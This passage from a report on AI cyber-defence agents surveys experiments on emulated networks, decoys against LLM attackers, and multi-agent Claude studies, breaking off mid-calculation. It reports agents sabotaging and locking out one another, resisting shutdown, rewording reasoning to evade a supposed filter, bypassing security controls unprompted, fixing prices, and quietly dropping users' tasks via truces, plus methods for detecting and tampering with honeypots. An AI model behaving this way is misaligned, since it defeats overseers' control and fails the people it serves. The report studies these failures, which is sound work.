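The researchers also added successful changes to one network one at a time, keeping the earlier ones in place and rolling back any change that weakened the combined defence or broke a connection. By the fourth change, the share of attack steps that worked had fallen by about 52 percentage points, and further changes added little. The researchers report only the combined effect and not the number of rollbacks, which would have been a rough measure of how often separately sensible changes clash.

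### Defenders that close everything

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues began with networks of 6 and 30 machines. The attacker, which ran on Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6, had an hour to collect "flags", secret files it could read only after taking full control of a machine. With no defence, it collected all 6 flags on the small network and 20 of 30 on the large one.

A defender on one important machine made little difference because the attacker could use a similar machine nearby. The attacker still took 4 of 6 flags and, depending on where the defender was, 18 to 21 of 30. It took no flags when every machine had a separate defender, with no coordination between them, or when a single defender controlled all the machines.

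The defence that earned that perfect score may not be usable. On the larger network, the defenders set the firewalls to refuse traffic by default, which the researchers say made every server unreachable. The defenders' instructions were to keep services running, but nobody measured whether legitimate users could still connect, so switching off the power would have earned the same score.

This was probably not emergent behaviour, because a test of one agent was enough to expose the danger. In one of the single-defender tests, the agent set its firewall to block everything before adding any exceptions, and locked itself out. The 30 defenders were copies of the same model with the same instructions, so they repeated that choice across the whole network, as in a correlated failure. They had few chances to clash because each controlled only its own machine. They also cost $63 in model fees, compared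 with $1.31 for the single defender that did equally well.

The researchers next used two commercial training ranges that were more complex and came from a company that employs some of them. The defender knew the network, held its passwords and started half an hour before the attacker. On a range that imitated a technology company, the attacker took control of 11 of 13 machines in just over four hours when there was no defender. Against a defender using the same model, it took control of 6 machines in twelve hours, but these still included the company's central login system.

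The defender had changed the staff passwords on the emulated network but left the factory password on the monitoring system, which had recorded the commands containing the new passwords. The attacker logged in to the monitoring system and read one of the new passwords. A simulator would show this only if its designers had thought to make the monitoring system store commands and let the attacker read them.

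On the second range, an attacker facing the same kind of defender took no machines in about seven hours. With no defender present, the attacker took 16 machines, but over several sessions totalling about 48 hours. A fairer comparison is with its sessions of four to eleven hours, in which it took three to eight machines. The defended network still did clearly better, but this result comes from only one session.

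The attacker changed tactics when blocked, for example by disguising its address, but did not learn from one session to the next. It was also noisy despite instructions to be stealthy, so the researchers think their results overstate how well the defenders would detect a careful intruder. Their headline claim that defenders cut the attacker's success to between 0% and 55% omits the tests with one defender on an important machine, in which the attacker took 60% to 70% of the flags.

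### Learning on the network itself

Du and Kiekintveld wanted a defender that could learn from few runs. Every five seconds, the defender can isolate or reboot a machine, record its activity in more detail, plant a decoy or wait. It learns to predict how the network will respond and practises mostly against those predictions. Each real run lasts 500 seconds, so eight copies of the network can complete at most about 4,100 runs in three days.

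The researchers used two scripted attackers, one that leaves a machine at the first sign of a decoy and one that often carries on. Against the cautious attacker, the trained defender lost an average of 48 points per run. Defenders trained for the same time with two standard learning methods lost 102 and 118 points, one that followed hand-written rules lost 138, and one that did nothing lost 178. The order was the same against the bolder attacker.

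The points cover both the attacker's progress and the disruption to simulated staff, but the paper gives only the total, so we can't tell how much of the improvement staff would notice. The new method also trained with a record of what the attacker had done. The two standard methods did not use this record, and a company would not have it during a real intrusion. That makes the results weaker evidence for training on a working network, even though the finished defender doesn't need the record.

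When the defender was unsure which attacker it faced, it sometimes alternated between isolating a machine and rebooting it. This closely resembles the wholesaler's database cycle, but a single agent produced it, so it was not emergent.

### What these networks can reveal about groups of agents

Emulated networks are well suited to finding timing faults. In Du and Kiekintveld's experiment, isolation took less than a second, while a reboot took two to six seconds. The defender made a decision every five seconds, so a reboot could still be under way when the next decision was due. A second agent might check the same machine during the reboot and mistake its lack of response for an attack.

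An emulated copy of the wholesaler's network, with its real order software and simulated clerks, would also produce the burst of reconnections behind the database cycle without anyone having to program it. The cycle would then appear as soon as the patching, isolating and restoring agents ran together. But a less regular timing fault might be hard to reproduce. Du and Kiekintveld found that simulated staff on different copies of their network fell out of step when a virtual machine lagged, so even runs with the same settings differed slightly.

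Emulated networks can also expose clashes over shared tools, where one agent's attempt to improve security disables all the others. On the technology company's range, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues repeated the test with a smaller language model as the defender, and it created 66 agents that worked in parallel from one computer. Four hours in, one agent turned off password logins on that computer to tighten security, without first installing a key that would let the team back in. The whole defence lost access for the rest of the session. The attacker already had the company's passwords by then, so the lockout did not decide the result.

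Rare events are much harder to detect. If two agents clash in one session out of 1,000, a tester would need about 3,000 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing the clash at least once. At an hour each, those sessions would take 125 days on one copy of the network, and at $63 a session for 30 defenders, they would cost $189,000. Eight copies of the network could finish 3,000 of Du and Kiekintveld's eight-minute runs in under three days, including the time to reset the machines. But runs that short would end long before a lockout that happens in the fourth hour.

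A runaway chain of isolations can also be hard to recognise on a small network. With the earlier spreading rate of 1.2, a runaway chain on a network of 30 machines would stop at about 9 isolated machines. That is close to the average of 5.7 for chains that die out by themselves, so a tester could easily confuse the two.

None of the three studies put defence agents from different suppliers on the same network, and none came close to the scale of the planned Cyber Shield. The second commercial range imitated two connected organisations, a healthcare provider and a government agency. But one defender held the passwords for both, so the test could not show what happens when each organisation's agents protect only its own network.

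## Experiments on deception against attacking agents

Scripted attackers, such as those in Du and Kiekintveld's experiment, react to decoys as their designers programmed them to. To measure how effective decoys are, researchers need attackers that make their own decisions, and the first large experiments used people.

### What decoys did to human attackers

*Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyses an experiment in which 123 professional penetration testers each spent a day attacking a separate copy of the same network. Each copy had 50 real machines, and about half of the testers also faced 50 decoys, which answered scans much as the real machines did but which nobody could break into. The organisers told roughly half of the testers in each group, with and without decoys, that there might be deception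 on the network.

The decoys slowed the testers down. Testers who faced them typed commands against an average of 22.8 real machines, 29% fewer than the 32.0 for testers who faced none. They also made about half as many attempts to exploit the network's best-known weakness on real machines, 1.9 per tester compared with 3.9. Six testers who faced decoys copied valuable files, compared with 13 who faced none, though this difference is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

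The testers were also bad at telling decoys from real machines. Of the commands that named a particular machine, 52% named a decoy, about the share expected from choosing at random. Only one tester correctly identified any decoys, and that tester also mistook several real machines for fakes, reporting that "Every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot."

The timing of the alerts may matter more to a defence agent than the delay. Every tester who faced decoys set off a decoy alert before reporting a successful break-in to a real machine. On average, the first alert came after 12 to 21 minutes, while testers took more than two hours to aim the most popular attack tool at a real machine. An isolating agent that acted on the first alert would have had plenty of time.

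Decoys may work best when attackers know that deception may be present, as Ferguson-Walter and colleagues conclude, but their evidence is ambiguous. Warned testers aimed the attack tool at twice as many decoys as unwarned testers did (3.4 against 1.7), which the researchers count as wasted effort. Only 11 warned testers tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 unwarned testers. The researchers count this as slower progress, but it could equally mean that the warning helped testers avoid decoys. The paper leaves out comparisons that were not statistically significant, so readers can't tell how many measures showed no effect. A warning without decoys made no significant difference.

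Deception affected people partly by confusing and frustrating them. An attacking agent may have no equivalent of these reactions, so the results for people may not apply to agents.

### Decoys that respond to the attacker

Fixed decoys seem to have little effect on language-model agents. *AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 of them, including misleading files and fake credentials, on six language models. On average, the decoys influenced fewer than a fifth of the 20 steps examined.

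Their alternative, AgentSnare, builds its decoys while the attacker explores. If the attacker asks for a configuration file that doesn't exist yet, a small language model invents the contents, such as the address of an internal database and an account that can log in to it. A conventional program then compares the file with a record of everything the attacker has seen, rejects any contradiction and adds the new facts to the record. If the attacker looks for the database next, its details will match the file. To train the small model, the researchers had a larger one propose several decoys at each step, simulated an attacker's response to each, and kept the decoy that best sustained the attacker's interest.

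The AgentSnare experiments paired each of four attacker models with 15 web applications that had known vulnerabilities. No attacker compromised a real application in any of the 60 pairings, even with three attempts at each. Decoys took up 49.9% of the attackers' actions, and 89.5% of the attackers' claims of success relied on evidence from decoys.

The decoys may not be the only reason that no attacker succeeded. The real applications stayed within reach throughout, and half of the attackers' actions went somewhere other than the decoys. Some attackers would probably have failed even without the decoys, because the applications come from CVE-Bench, a difficult set of real web vulnerabilities. On the 40 critical tasks in that set, two other attackers succeeded in only 65% and 50% of undefended tests.

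Wang, Yu and Sun (2026), in *AgentTrap*, found a much smaller effect. They built a web application with one real flaw and a separate decoy page, then ran eight publicly available attacking agents against it. Each agent used two different language models and had three attempts with each, which makes 48 runs per defence. The attackers stole the protected data in

- 46 runs with no defence
- 44 runs with a fixed decoy
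- 43 runs with a decoy that changed its behaviour after three contacts
- 38 runs with AgentTrap, which adjusted its responses to what the attacker had done

Attacks succeeded in eight fewer runs with AgentTrap than with no defence, and two agents, CAI and PentestAgent, account for six of those eight. Four of the other agents stole the data in every run, whatever the defence. The flaw in this test was also easy to exploit, since undefended attacks succeeded 96% of the time. That may explain part of the gap between the two systems, because an attacker that quickly finds a real way in has little reason to explore a decoy.

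AgentTrap's decoy page also requested the attacker's API key, the secret that an agent uses to access its language model. It obtained a key in nine of the 48 runs, and all nine keys came from CAI and PentestAgent. If a company uses either program as its friendly red agent, its deception agent could obtain the company's own API key.

### Moving the attacker to a copy

AgentSnare and AgentTrap both leave the real flaw open to any attacker that ignores the bait. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) tests a defence that closes this route once it has identified an attacker.

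Before any attack, one language-model agent reads the application's source code and predicts up to ten places that an attacker might try. A second agent plans fake pages and credentials to go with them. During an attack, a conventional program monitors each client without needing a language model. If a client uses a fake credential, opens a fake page or attacks one of the predicted places, the program sends all of that client's later requests to an isolated copy of the application that holds a fake secret. An extended version of the defence adds a language model that creates new decoys on the copy during the attack, as well as more rules for identifying attackers.

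The researchers used two attackers, Claude Opus 4.8 and ARTEX, the framework that criminals have used in real intrusions. The table gives the number of tasks in which each compromised the real application.

| Attacker and tasks | No defence | Planned decoys and copy | Extended version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 CVE-Bench tasks | 26 | 5 | 1 |
| ARTEX, the same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 | 0 |
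| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is the best evidence because neither ARTEX nor the new tasks influenced the design. The first row is the weakest because the researchers planned the decoys knowing how Opus 4.8 behaved on those tasks. They also kept only one run of each task under each defence, and nine of the 40 tasks in the middle row had no valid run with the planned decoys. ARTEX had succeeded without a defence on 30 of the tasks that had a valid run with the planned decoys. With the decoys, its success rate on those 30 tasks could still be as high as 11.6%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval.

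Roh and colleagues also found that in 61 of the 120 tasks that ARTEX attempted against the two versions of the defence, its attack worked on the copy and left the real application unharmed. Because these attacks worked, protecting the real application depended on identifying the attacker in time. On the CVE-Bench tasks, the defence did so after a median of six requests and 27 seconds. But the plans had predicted the location of the real flaw in only 22 of 39 applications. In the other 17, the defence relied on the attacker touching something else suspicious first, which ARTEX always did but a less active attacker might not.

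A defender could have used the same warning signs to block the attacker outright. The experiments did not test this, so it is unknown whether the copy protects an application better than an error message would. The copy can also mislead whoever is behind the attack. ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs, including 20 in which it had no working attack. Opus 4.8 never did so in 80 runs.

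The experiments simulated legitimate users only in a very simple form. After each run with decoys, the researchers sent a program to follow the application's links, and in 117 runs the defence never classified it as an attacker. But this program did not log in, search or upload anything. It also had its own connection, so the defence did not have to separate its requests from those of other clients. The defence never returns a diverted client to the real application. If it misclassified one of the wholesaler's customers, their orders would go into the copy and would not be shipped.

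### What decoys add to ordinary repairs

*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) examines what decoys contribute once a company has repaired a flaw it knows about. The test service held records that could be exported with a secret key, and one of its debugging pages leaked the key.

Ghifiardi first placed decoys beside the leaking page. A language model with 9.7 billion parameters, small by current standards, ignored both fixed and changing decoys, read the leaked key and exported the records in six requests. He ran each version only once, but the result illustrates how an attacker with a real way in can bypass optional bait.

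In the main experiment, an even smaller model made 20 attempts under each of three conditions. When the page leaked the real key, the model exported the records all 20 times. When Ghifiardi removed the page, it never exported them. When he kept the page but had it return a fake key, the model also never exported them, and the service identified the attacker and cut it off in 19 of the 20 attempts.

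The fake key therefore added detection but could not add measurable protection, because the repair alone had already reduced successful attacks to zero. With only 20 attempts, the true success rate under either defence could still be as high as 16%. The other studies left a real flaw in place, so they measured what decoys do for a company that hasn't repaired it. That is a fair test for flaws nobody has found yet, but it exaggerates the value of decoys against known flaws.

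### Friendly clients that take the bait

Ghifiardi also tested what happens to legitimate clients when a decoy's alarm automatically cuts off whoever triggered it. In a test on Google's cloud service, an attacker logged in to a decoy and then tried to export the records with a valid key. The service refused the request within 303 milliseconds of the start of the decoy login. A legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests.

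That client was a script that never touched the decoy. The test shows that a narrow response can leave uninvolved clients unaffected, but a company with several defence agents also needs to know what happens when a friendly agent touches the decoy.

Ghifiardi's last experiment is a rare test of whether decoys catch friendly agents. He ran groups of attacking agents against the service alongside one legitimate language-model agent. In one run, the legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but opened the debugging page anyway, used the fake key it found there instead, and lost its access. In another run, with a larger model, the legitimate agent saw the fake key and left it alone. In a third, the legitimate agent ran out of time. Three runs with small models are too few to show how often decoys catch friendly agents, but they show that it can happen in practice.

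Even a low rate would matter. The earlier estimate that 97% of decoy alarms are correct assumed that a clean machine touches a decoy on one day in 100,000. If friendly agents raise that to one day in 1,000, the share of correct alarms becomes

0.001 × 0.3 / (0.001 × 0.3 + 0.999 × 0.001) ≈ 23%.

An isolating agent that treated every decoy alarm as proof would then be wrong more than three times out of four. Ghifiardi recommends treating the use of bait as strong but inconclusive evidence, and responding in ways that are limited and easy to reverse. His system restored access after 15 minutes, which would be a tolerable delay for a reporting tool but perhaps not for the wholesaler's restoring agent during an intrusion.

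### Attackers who expect decoys

In most of these experiments, the attackers were not specifically prepared for decoys. Roh and colleagues did tell their attackers to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts, but gave them no method for recognising a trap.

Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *Rouxii*, compared two versions of an attacking agent that were identical except that one's instructions explained the published signs of common honeypots. Across three language models and eleven network layouts, the uninformed version correctly identified 19% of the honeypots and the informed version 97%. Both wrongly suspected the real service 0.7% of the time. The signs appeared about equally often in what the two versions observed, so the uninformed version had the evidence but failed to interpret it.

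Changing an agent's instructions takes almost no effort, so defenders should expect capable attackers to do it. However, the experiment used popular open-source honeypots whose weaknesses researchers had already published. Owners often make such honeypots even easier to recognise by leaving them on their default settings. *SoK: Honeypots & LLMs*, by Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues, cites a study that found more than 19,000 honeypots on the internet by looking for 20 known default responses. Decoys that a company designs itself, or that a system such as AgentSnare generates during the attack, may be harder to spot.

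An attacker that recognises a decoy can also tamper with it. Cordeiro and colleagues disabled one type of honeypot without setting off its monitoring, and falsified the information that another type gave out. They reported the flaws to the software's maintainers. An isolating agent that relied on the disabled honeypot would receive no alerts and carry on as though the network were safe. Old software makes this more likely. An internet-wide survey that Cordeiro and colleagues cite found that 27% of 7,605 honeypots had not been updated for at least 31 months. The wholesaler's patching agent should therefore be built to update the program that runs each decoy but leave the planted weaknesses alone.

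*LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) tested whether recognising decoys helps an attacker choose better targets. The test network had 12 real machines and 8 honeypots, and the attacking agent had a fixed budget for its language model. Before any attack, a first check rejected half of the honeypots and none of the real machines, which raised the share of real machines among the remaining targets from 60% to 75%. After breaking in, the agent used a second check to decide whether to continue.

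With $5 to spend, the agent broke into an average of 3.66 real machines. It broke into 3.00 when it divided the money equally among the machines, and 2.33 when it chose targets at random. Each average comes from three runs, so the totals were about 11, 9 and 7. With $1, the three methods did equally well, because the agent could barely afford to break into anything.

The second check had a larger effect on wasted money, cutting the agent's average cost for each honeypot it entered from $0.50 to $0.04. If this result held elsewhere, decoys would lose most of their power to use up an attacker's resources, which is one of the reasons the NCSC recommends them. But the check worked perfectly in this experiment partly because Xie and colleagues had set up the real machines and the honeypots to differ on what it measured. They might not differ in this way on a real network.

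Defenders can use decoys to study attackers. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, built decoy services that require a visitor to do small tasks, such as writing a short explanation, before giving it what it requested. The responses let them identify which of 15 language models was behind an attack about 90% of the time. A deception agent might use this information to choose its bait, since the agents in the AgentTrap experiment differed so much in what fooled them. Knowing the model would not help the wholesaler distinguish an intruder from its friendly red agent if both ran on the same model.

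### How adaptation changes the sums

Suppose part of the wholesaler's network contains 20 real hosts and 20 decoys. An attacker that can't tell them apart has a 50% chance of choosing a real one. A more careful attacker inspects each host first and skips any that looks suspicious. It correctly suspects 80% of the decoys and wrongly suspects 10% of the real hosts. That leaves 4 decoys and 18 real hosts, so its chance of choosing a real host is

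18 / (18 + 4) ≈ 82%.

The decoys still protect two real hosts, which the attacker mistakes for decoys and leaves alone. But the careful attacker sets off fewer alarms. If it attacks five hosts, it hits at least one decoy 67% of the time, compared with 98% for an attacker that can't tell decoys from real hosts.

This assumes that the inspection goes unnoticed. If the decoys raise an alarm at the slightest contact, they detect the careful attacker as soon as it starts inspecting them. Adaptation would then reduce the decoys' ability to divert attackers much more than their ability to detect them. But the patching agent also makes slight contact with the decoys every night, so the company could use these alarms only if it could reliably recognise its own agents.

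The measured rates give similar results. With Xie and colleagues' first check, which caught half of the honeypots and wrongly rejected no real machines, the attacker would have a 67% chance of choosing a real host. With the rates from *Rouxii*, where 97% of honeypots were caught and 0.7% of real machines were wrongly rejected, the chance would be 97%, and the decoys would divert almost no attackers.

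The company could respond by adding decoys, but it would need 90 instead of 20 to bring the careful attacker's chance back down from 82% to 50%. It would do better to make the original 20 more convincing. If the attacker suspected only 40% of them, its chance would fall to 60%.

The company could also make real hosts look like decoys, as Landsborough and colleagues propose. Suppose the attacker suspects 80% of these disguised hosts, the same share as for decoys, and still suspects 10% of the other real hosts.

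| Real hosts disguised | Targets left: real, decoy | Chance that a chosen target is real | Real hosts skipped | Chance that a skipped host is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18, 4 | 82% | 2 | 11% |
| 10 | 11, 4 | 73% | 9 | 36% |
| 20 | 4, 4 | 50% | 16 | 50% |

Disguising all 20 real hosts protects 16 of them, but only from an attacker that keeps trusting the signs. The signs no longer distinguish real hosts from decoys, so an attacker that realises this can ignore them and choose among all 40 hosts with the same 50% chance of success, which leaves every real host exposed. Disguising 10 is more stable because the attacker still does better by avoiding suspicious hosts. Its chance of success is 73% on the other hosts and 36% on the suspicious ones.

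The company would naturally disguise its most valuable hosts, such as the order database, but this creates a new weakness if the attacker learns of it. Suppose the attacker values each disguised host at v times an ordinary one. The average value of a host that looks suspicious is then (8v + 1)/25, and that of a host that doesn't is (2v + 9)/15. These are equal when v is 3. If v is higher, the attacker should target suspicious-looking hosts first. The company would then have to change which hosts it disguises, and the two sides could begin to cycle through strategies.

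These calculations treat all attackers alike. They also ignore the resources needed to inspect hosts and the risk of misleading the company's own agents. Landsborough and colleagues cite a simple two-machine game-theory model of disguise in which the defender gained only a small advantage.

### Several deceptions at once

Landsborough and colleagues divide deceptions into three layers: the network (such as false routes and changing addresses), the host (such as fake system information) and the data (such as planted files). They expect a combination of deceptions to work better than any single one, partly because an attacker who ignores one odd sign may give up after several. They also warn that deceptions could conflict if a company deploys them haphazardly.

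To see how, suppose the wholesaler buys two deception products. One moves the decoy servers to new addresses every hour. The other plants a file that lists the decoys' addresses, to lead intruders to them. An intruder opens the file two hours after the product created it, finds nothing at any of the addresses, and becomes suspicious of the whole network. Suppose each product would fool the intruder 60% of the time if used alone. If they worked independently, at least one would succeed 84% of the time. But if the contradiction halves each product's chance to 30%, at least one will succeed only

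1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51%

of the time. The company would have done better with either product alone. Neither supplier would have found the problem by testing its own product, so this is emergent behaviour.

In a 2024 research plan with no test results, Landsborough and colleagues propose to estimate how likely each deception is to work given which others the attacker has already seen. They also suggest "working agreements", which set out in advance what the operator and the automated system are each responsible for.

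Roh and colleagues' experiments provide a little evidence on both points. Recognising one decoy did not always stop ARTEX from reporting others as genuine. In ten runs it described something as a decoy or trap, and in five of those it still reported another planted secret as genuine. In one case, it worked out that a leaked administrator password was fake and then reported a planted key from the same file. The researchers did not establish the order in which ARTEX found the decoys, so it may sometimes have recognised one only after accepting another as genuine.

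Adding more deception did not clearly help either. On the 51 directly comparable tasks, ARTEX's attack succeeded only on the copy 26 times with the planned decoys and 29 times with the extended version. ARTEX reported planted secrets as genuine 10 and 17 times, respectively. Neither difference is statistically significant. The extended version also changed the rules for identifying attackers, so the experiment could not isolate the effect of the additional decoys.

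AgentSnare avoids contradictions by checking every new decoy against a single record of what the attacker has seen. Two products from different suppliers would need to share such a record to do the same. With a shared record, the wholesaler's intruder would have found working addresses in the planted file. But an attacker could steal the record, as they could any list of decoys.

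## Experiments with language-model agents that share a system

The two deception products in the last example fail because neither accounts for the other. A language-model agent can notice another agent's changes, and then has to decide what they mean and how to respond. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) reports a series of experiments on groups of such agents.

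The agents in these experiments all ran on versions of Anthropic's Claude. They rewrote programs, built games, set prices and assessed reports. None was a defence agent, although one group looked for security flaws in source code, not on a live network.

### Three agents and one server

In the conflict experiment, three copies of one model had to rewrite the same program on a shared server, one in Rust, one in Go and one in TypeScript, so at most one could succeed. The agents did not know about each other at first. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model.

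Every model soon treated the other agents' changes as deliberate interference. The agents stopped each other's programs, took away each other's access and disguised their own code, and they became more aggressive as the episode went on. Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds:

- force, in which one agent locked the others out
- passivity, in which all but one agent gave up
- truce, in which all three agreed on a way to end the conflict
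- no settlement within the four hours

With Mythos 5, the most capable model tested, 98% of the 120 episodes ended in a truce. About two episodes had one of the other three endings, but with only 120 episodes, the true combined share of those endings could be as high as 6%. With the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended by force or never settled. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours.

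The 98% includes episodes in which one agent locked the others out, then gave back their access and agreed to a truce. Anthropic concludes that models better at carrying out tasks do not necessarily coordinate better, and may use force sooner. If the wholesaler's isolating agent shut out the restoring agent for 20 minutes during an intrusion, a later truce would not recover the lost time.

Some truces also failed the users who had given the instructions. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest to see which language gave the fastest program. The Rust agent proposed it partly because it expected to win, and wrote in its reasoning that it should be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The other two agents accepted the result and abandoned their tasks. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), an independent commentary on the experiments, points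 out that two of the three users did not get what they had asked for and were not consulted.

A similar truce could end the loop in which the wholesaler's patching agent repairs decoys and its deception agent puts their weaknesses back. The patching agent might agree to skip every server that the deception agent names. The repairs to decoys would stop, but if the deception agent named a real server by mistake, that server would stay unpatched. The agents would have made this exemption without the company's approval, and the end of the loop would look like an improvement.

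### When defence agents might fight

The conflict experiment shows how agents can undo each other's work and then escalate. Two playbooks caught in such a loop would repeat the same actions indefinitely, whereas a language-model agent can look for a way to stop whatever is undoing its work.

For the result to apply to defence agents, they would need incompatible goals for the same machines, enough control to stop each other, and no reliable way to know each other's purposes. In the experiment, the researchers created the conflict and gave every agent full administrative rights, so *The Agents Called a Truce* argues that the first two conditions rarely occur together in ordinary use. It recommends giving agents only the rights they need.

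That would help less with defence agents, which need extensive rights to isolate or reinstall machines, including those running other agents. An agent that looks for intruders may also be especially quick to treat unexplained changes as an attack. The company could tell each agent which others are running, but an intruder might then pose as one of them.

There is some evidence that agents can fight even when their instructions don't conflict. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, as quoted in Hacker News' *System Card*, describes agents solving mathematics problems that sometimes started in the same directory by mistake, where they shared files and a rate limit on requests. Many shut down the others and tried to avoid being shut down themselves. Some wrongly concluded that a filter was reacting to particular words in their reasoning, so they changed their vocabulary.

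This was a single faulty set-up, so it doesn't show how often such conflicts occur. But nobody designed it to cause a conflict, and the agents' tasks were compatible. The wholesaler could create similar conditions by running several agents through one account with a model supplier, because they would compete for the same request allowance.

The security laboratory Irregular reported in March 2026 that agents doing routine office work on a simulated company network bypassed the network's security controls without being told to, according to TechRadar's *'No one asked them to'*.

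### Larger groups and shared work

Anthropic also asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. Each agent could propose changes to a shared version of the game. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but few made it into the game. Many conflicted with one another, and the agents then abandoned them.

The share of accepted changes fell as the groups grew, steeply for these two models. A trial with 10 agents would therefore have overestimated the acceptance rate for a group of 80. The same could happen with defence agents if each agent's work depends on changes the others make. This is a reason to be cautious about small trials of the Cyber Shield, because it would gain agents as more organisations joined.

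Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, an earlier Mythos model, got most of their changes accepted, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 had a high acceptance rate and also did substantial work on shared files. The CAGE 4 teams avoided clashes in much the same way as Opus 4.8, by giving each agent its own zone.

Appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference. *The Agents Called a Truce* attributes this to the chief executive's lack of power to cancel work or control budgets. If that is right, the wholesaler would gain little by telling its agents to obey the isolating agent, but could gain a lot from a gateway that can refuse an action. The experiment did not include a chief executive with these powers, so the explanation remains untested.

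Cooperation worked better when the agents did not depend on each other. In the search for security flaws, 45 Mythos Preview agents examined 15 open-source projects, sharing a forum and reviewing each other's findings. They found 266 flaws, compared with 21 for agents that searched assigned parts of the code separately. But the cooperating agents also processed about four times as many tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), 27 million against 6.5 million, and about half of their findings were outside the code assigned to the separate agents. Within that code, Anthropic judged the two methods about equally efficient.

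Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets of results, so the cooperating group missed 9 of the 21 that the separate agents found. A company using friendly red agents to examine its own software might do best to run both kinds of search. The result is weaker evidence about red agents on a live network, where one agent's attack can crash a server that another is testing or alert the defenders to both agents.

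### Copies that make the same choice

In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents started at the same time and each had to name its branch, a separate working copy of the program. Eighteen of them chose exactly the same name. Two agents picked at random from the 30 would have matched at least

(18 × 17) / (30 × 29) ≈ 35%

of the time, although they could have chosen almost any name. Other groups showed the same tendency. When Anthropic asked agents to create something impressive, more than half built one of just two kinds of program, and agents with similar projects ran into similar problems even though they could talk to each other. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, all the agents adopted the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same moment, which lowered everyone's score.

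In an Anthropic software project, agents worked well in parallel while there were many separate faults to fix, because each could pick a different one. When they moved on to compiling the Linux kernel, which was effectively one large task, they all hit the same fault, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes.

These results illustrate correlated failure and apply best to defence agents that run on the same model, have similar instructions and see similar information. The 30 defenders that all closed their firewalls on an emulated network met those conditions. The wholesaler's isolating and restoring agents differ more, since one reads alerts and the other inspects files. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than those in its experiments because they will have different backgrounds and will not all be Claude.

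Two products with different names may run on the same model. A company could test for shared errors by giving both the same set of misleading incidents and counting how often both get the same incident wrong.

### A queue that everyone floods

In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system that could handle only a limited number. They had no other means of coordinating, so they wrote small programs that requested a place about 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117.

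Anthropic attributes this to agents making similar decisions. That may be part of the explanation, but agents built on different models could flood the queue too, because each gains by asking more often than the rest. Without a comparison group that mixes agents built on different models, we can't tell how much the similarity contributed. The figures also come from a single run.

The wholesaler's gateway, which approves 20 isolations an hour, is a similar queue. If it picks requests at random, an agent that asks 30 times a second submits 1,800 requests for every one from an agent that asks once a minute. The second agent then almost never gets an approval, even if its request concerns the login server. The flood could also slow the gateway until it approved nothing.

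The defence agents could flood the gateway only if they could send unlimited requests or write programs that did so. A playbook with a fixed delay between attempts would not flood it unless there were very many copies of the playbook. The company can also prevent flooding at the gateway by holding one request per machine, ranking requests by urgency and ignoring repeats. *The Agents Called a Truce* similarly recommends building quotas and waiting times into the system instead of relying on the agents to restrain themselves.

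### Agents that stop competing

Anthropic tested unplanned coordination with a pricing game. Three to eight agents sold the same product, paid the same wholesale price and had instructions to maximise their own profit. In theory, each seller should keep undercutting the others until hardly any profit remains. When the agents could exchange private messages, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list.

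Anthropic's agents seem to have needed much less time than the pricing software at German petrol stations, presumably because a language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about price wars. The wholesaler's red and deception agents might therefore not need months of learning to reach their harmful arrangement, in which the red agent attacks decoys and the deception agent makes those attacks easier. But they would still need scores that reward the arrangement, and would have to treat those scores as goals. A language-model agent told plainly to find weaknesses in real servers has less reason to take part.

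### Whom to believe

Agents that share a system also have to decide whether to trust each other's reports. Anthropic tested how well an agent copes when one of its sources lies. The agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it could not observe. It relied on overlapping reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent that a scout might be unreliable.

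As the dishonest scout lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy in choosing routes fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. The listener could catch the liar because its false reports eventually contradicted those of honest scouts who had seen the same thing.

A second experiment tested for the opposite problem, in which a group ignores a member who is right. Four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as two job candidates, and then voted. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, but individual members held other facts that should have decided the choice in favour of the better one. Over 400 episodes per model, a majority voted for the better option about 85% of the time in Mythos 5 groups, but only 17% to 36% of the time in groups of other models. A single agent that had all the facts was right almost every time.

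If four agents voted by tossing coins, the better option would get at least three votes 31% of the time. If Anthropic counted ties as failures, most of the models did little better than chance, and some did worse. Anthropic notes that groups of people make the same error. They tend to settle on what everyone already knows, while members with other information keep it to themselves or give up once the rest seem to agree.

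The experiments imply opposite adjustments, because a liar and the only member who knows an important fact both say something that nobody else supports. An agent that becomes more suspicious of such reports rejects more lies, but also more facts that only one member knows.

An example from the wholesaler's network shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the evidence that all the agents share gives a 20% chance that the login server is compromised. The restoring agent then reports an altered system file that no other agent has seen. An honest restoring agent would make this report 90% of the time if the server were compromised and 1% of the time if it were clean. A restoring agent under an intruder's control would make it in either case, to get the server cut off. Let s be the probability that the isolating agent gives to such control, whatever the state of the server. The odds that the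 server is compromised are then

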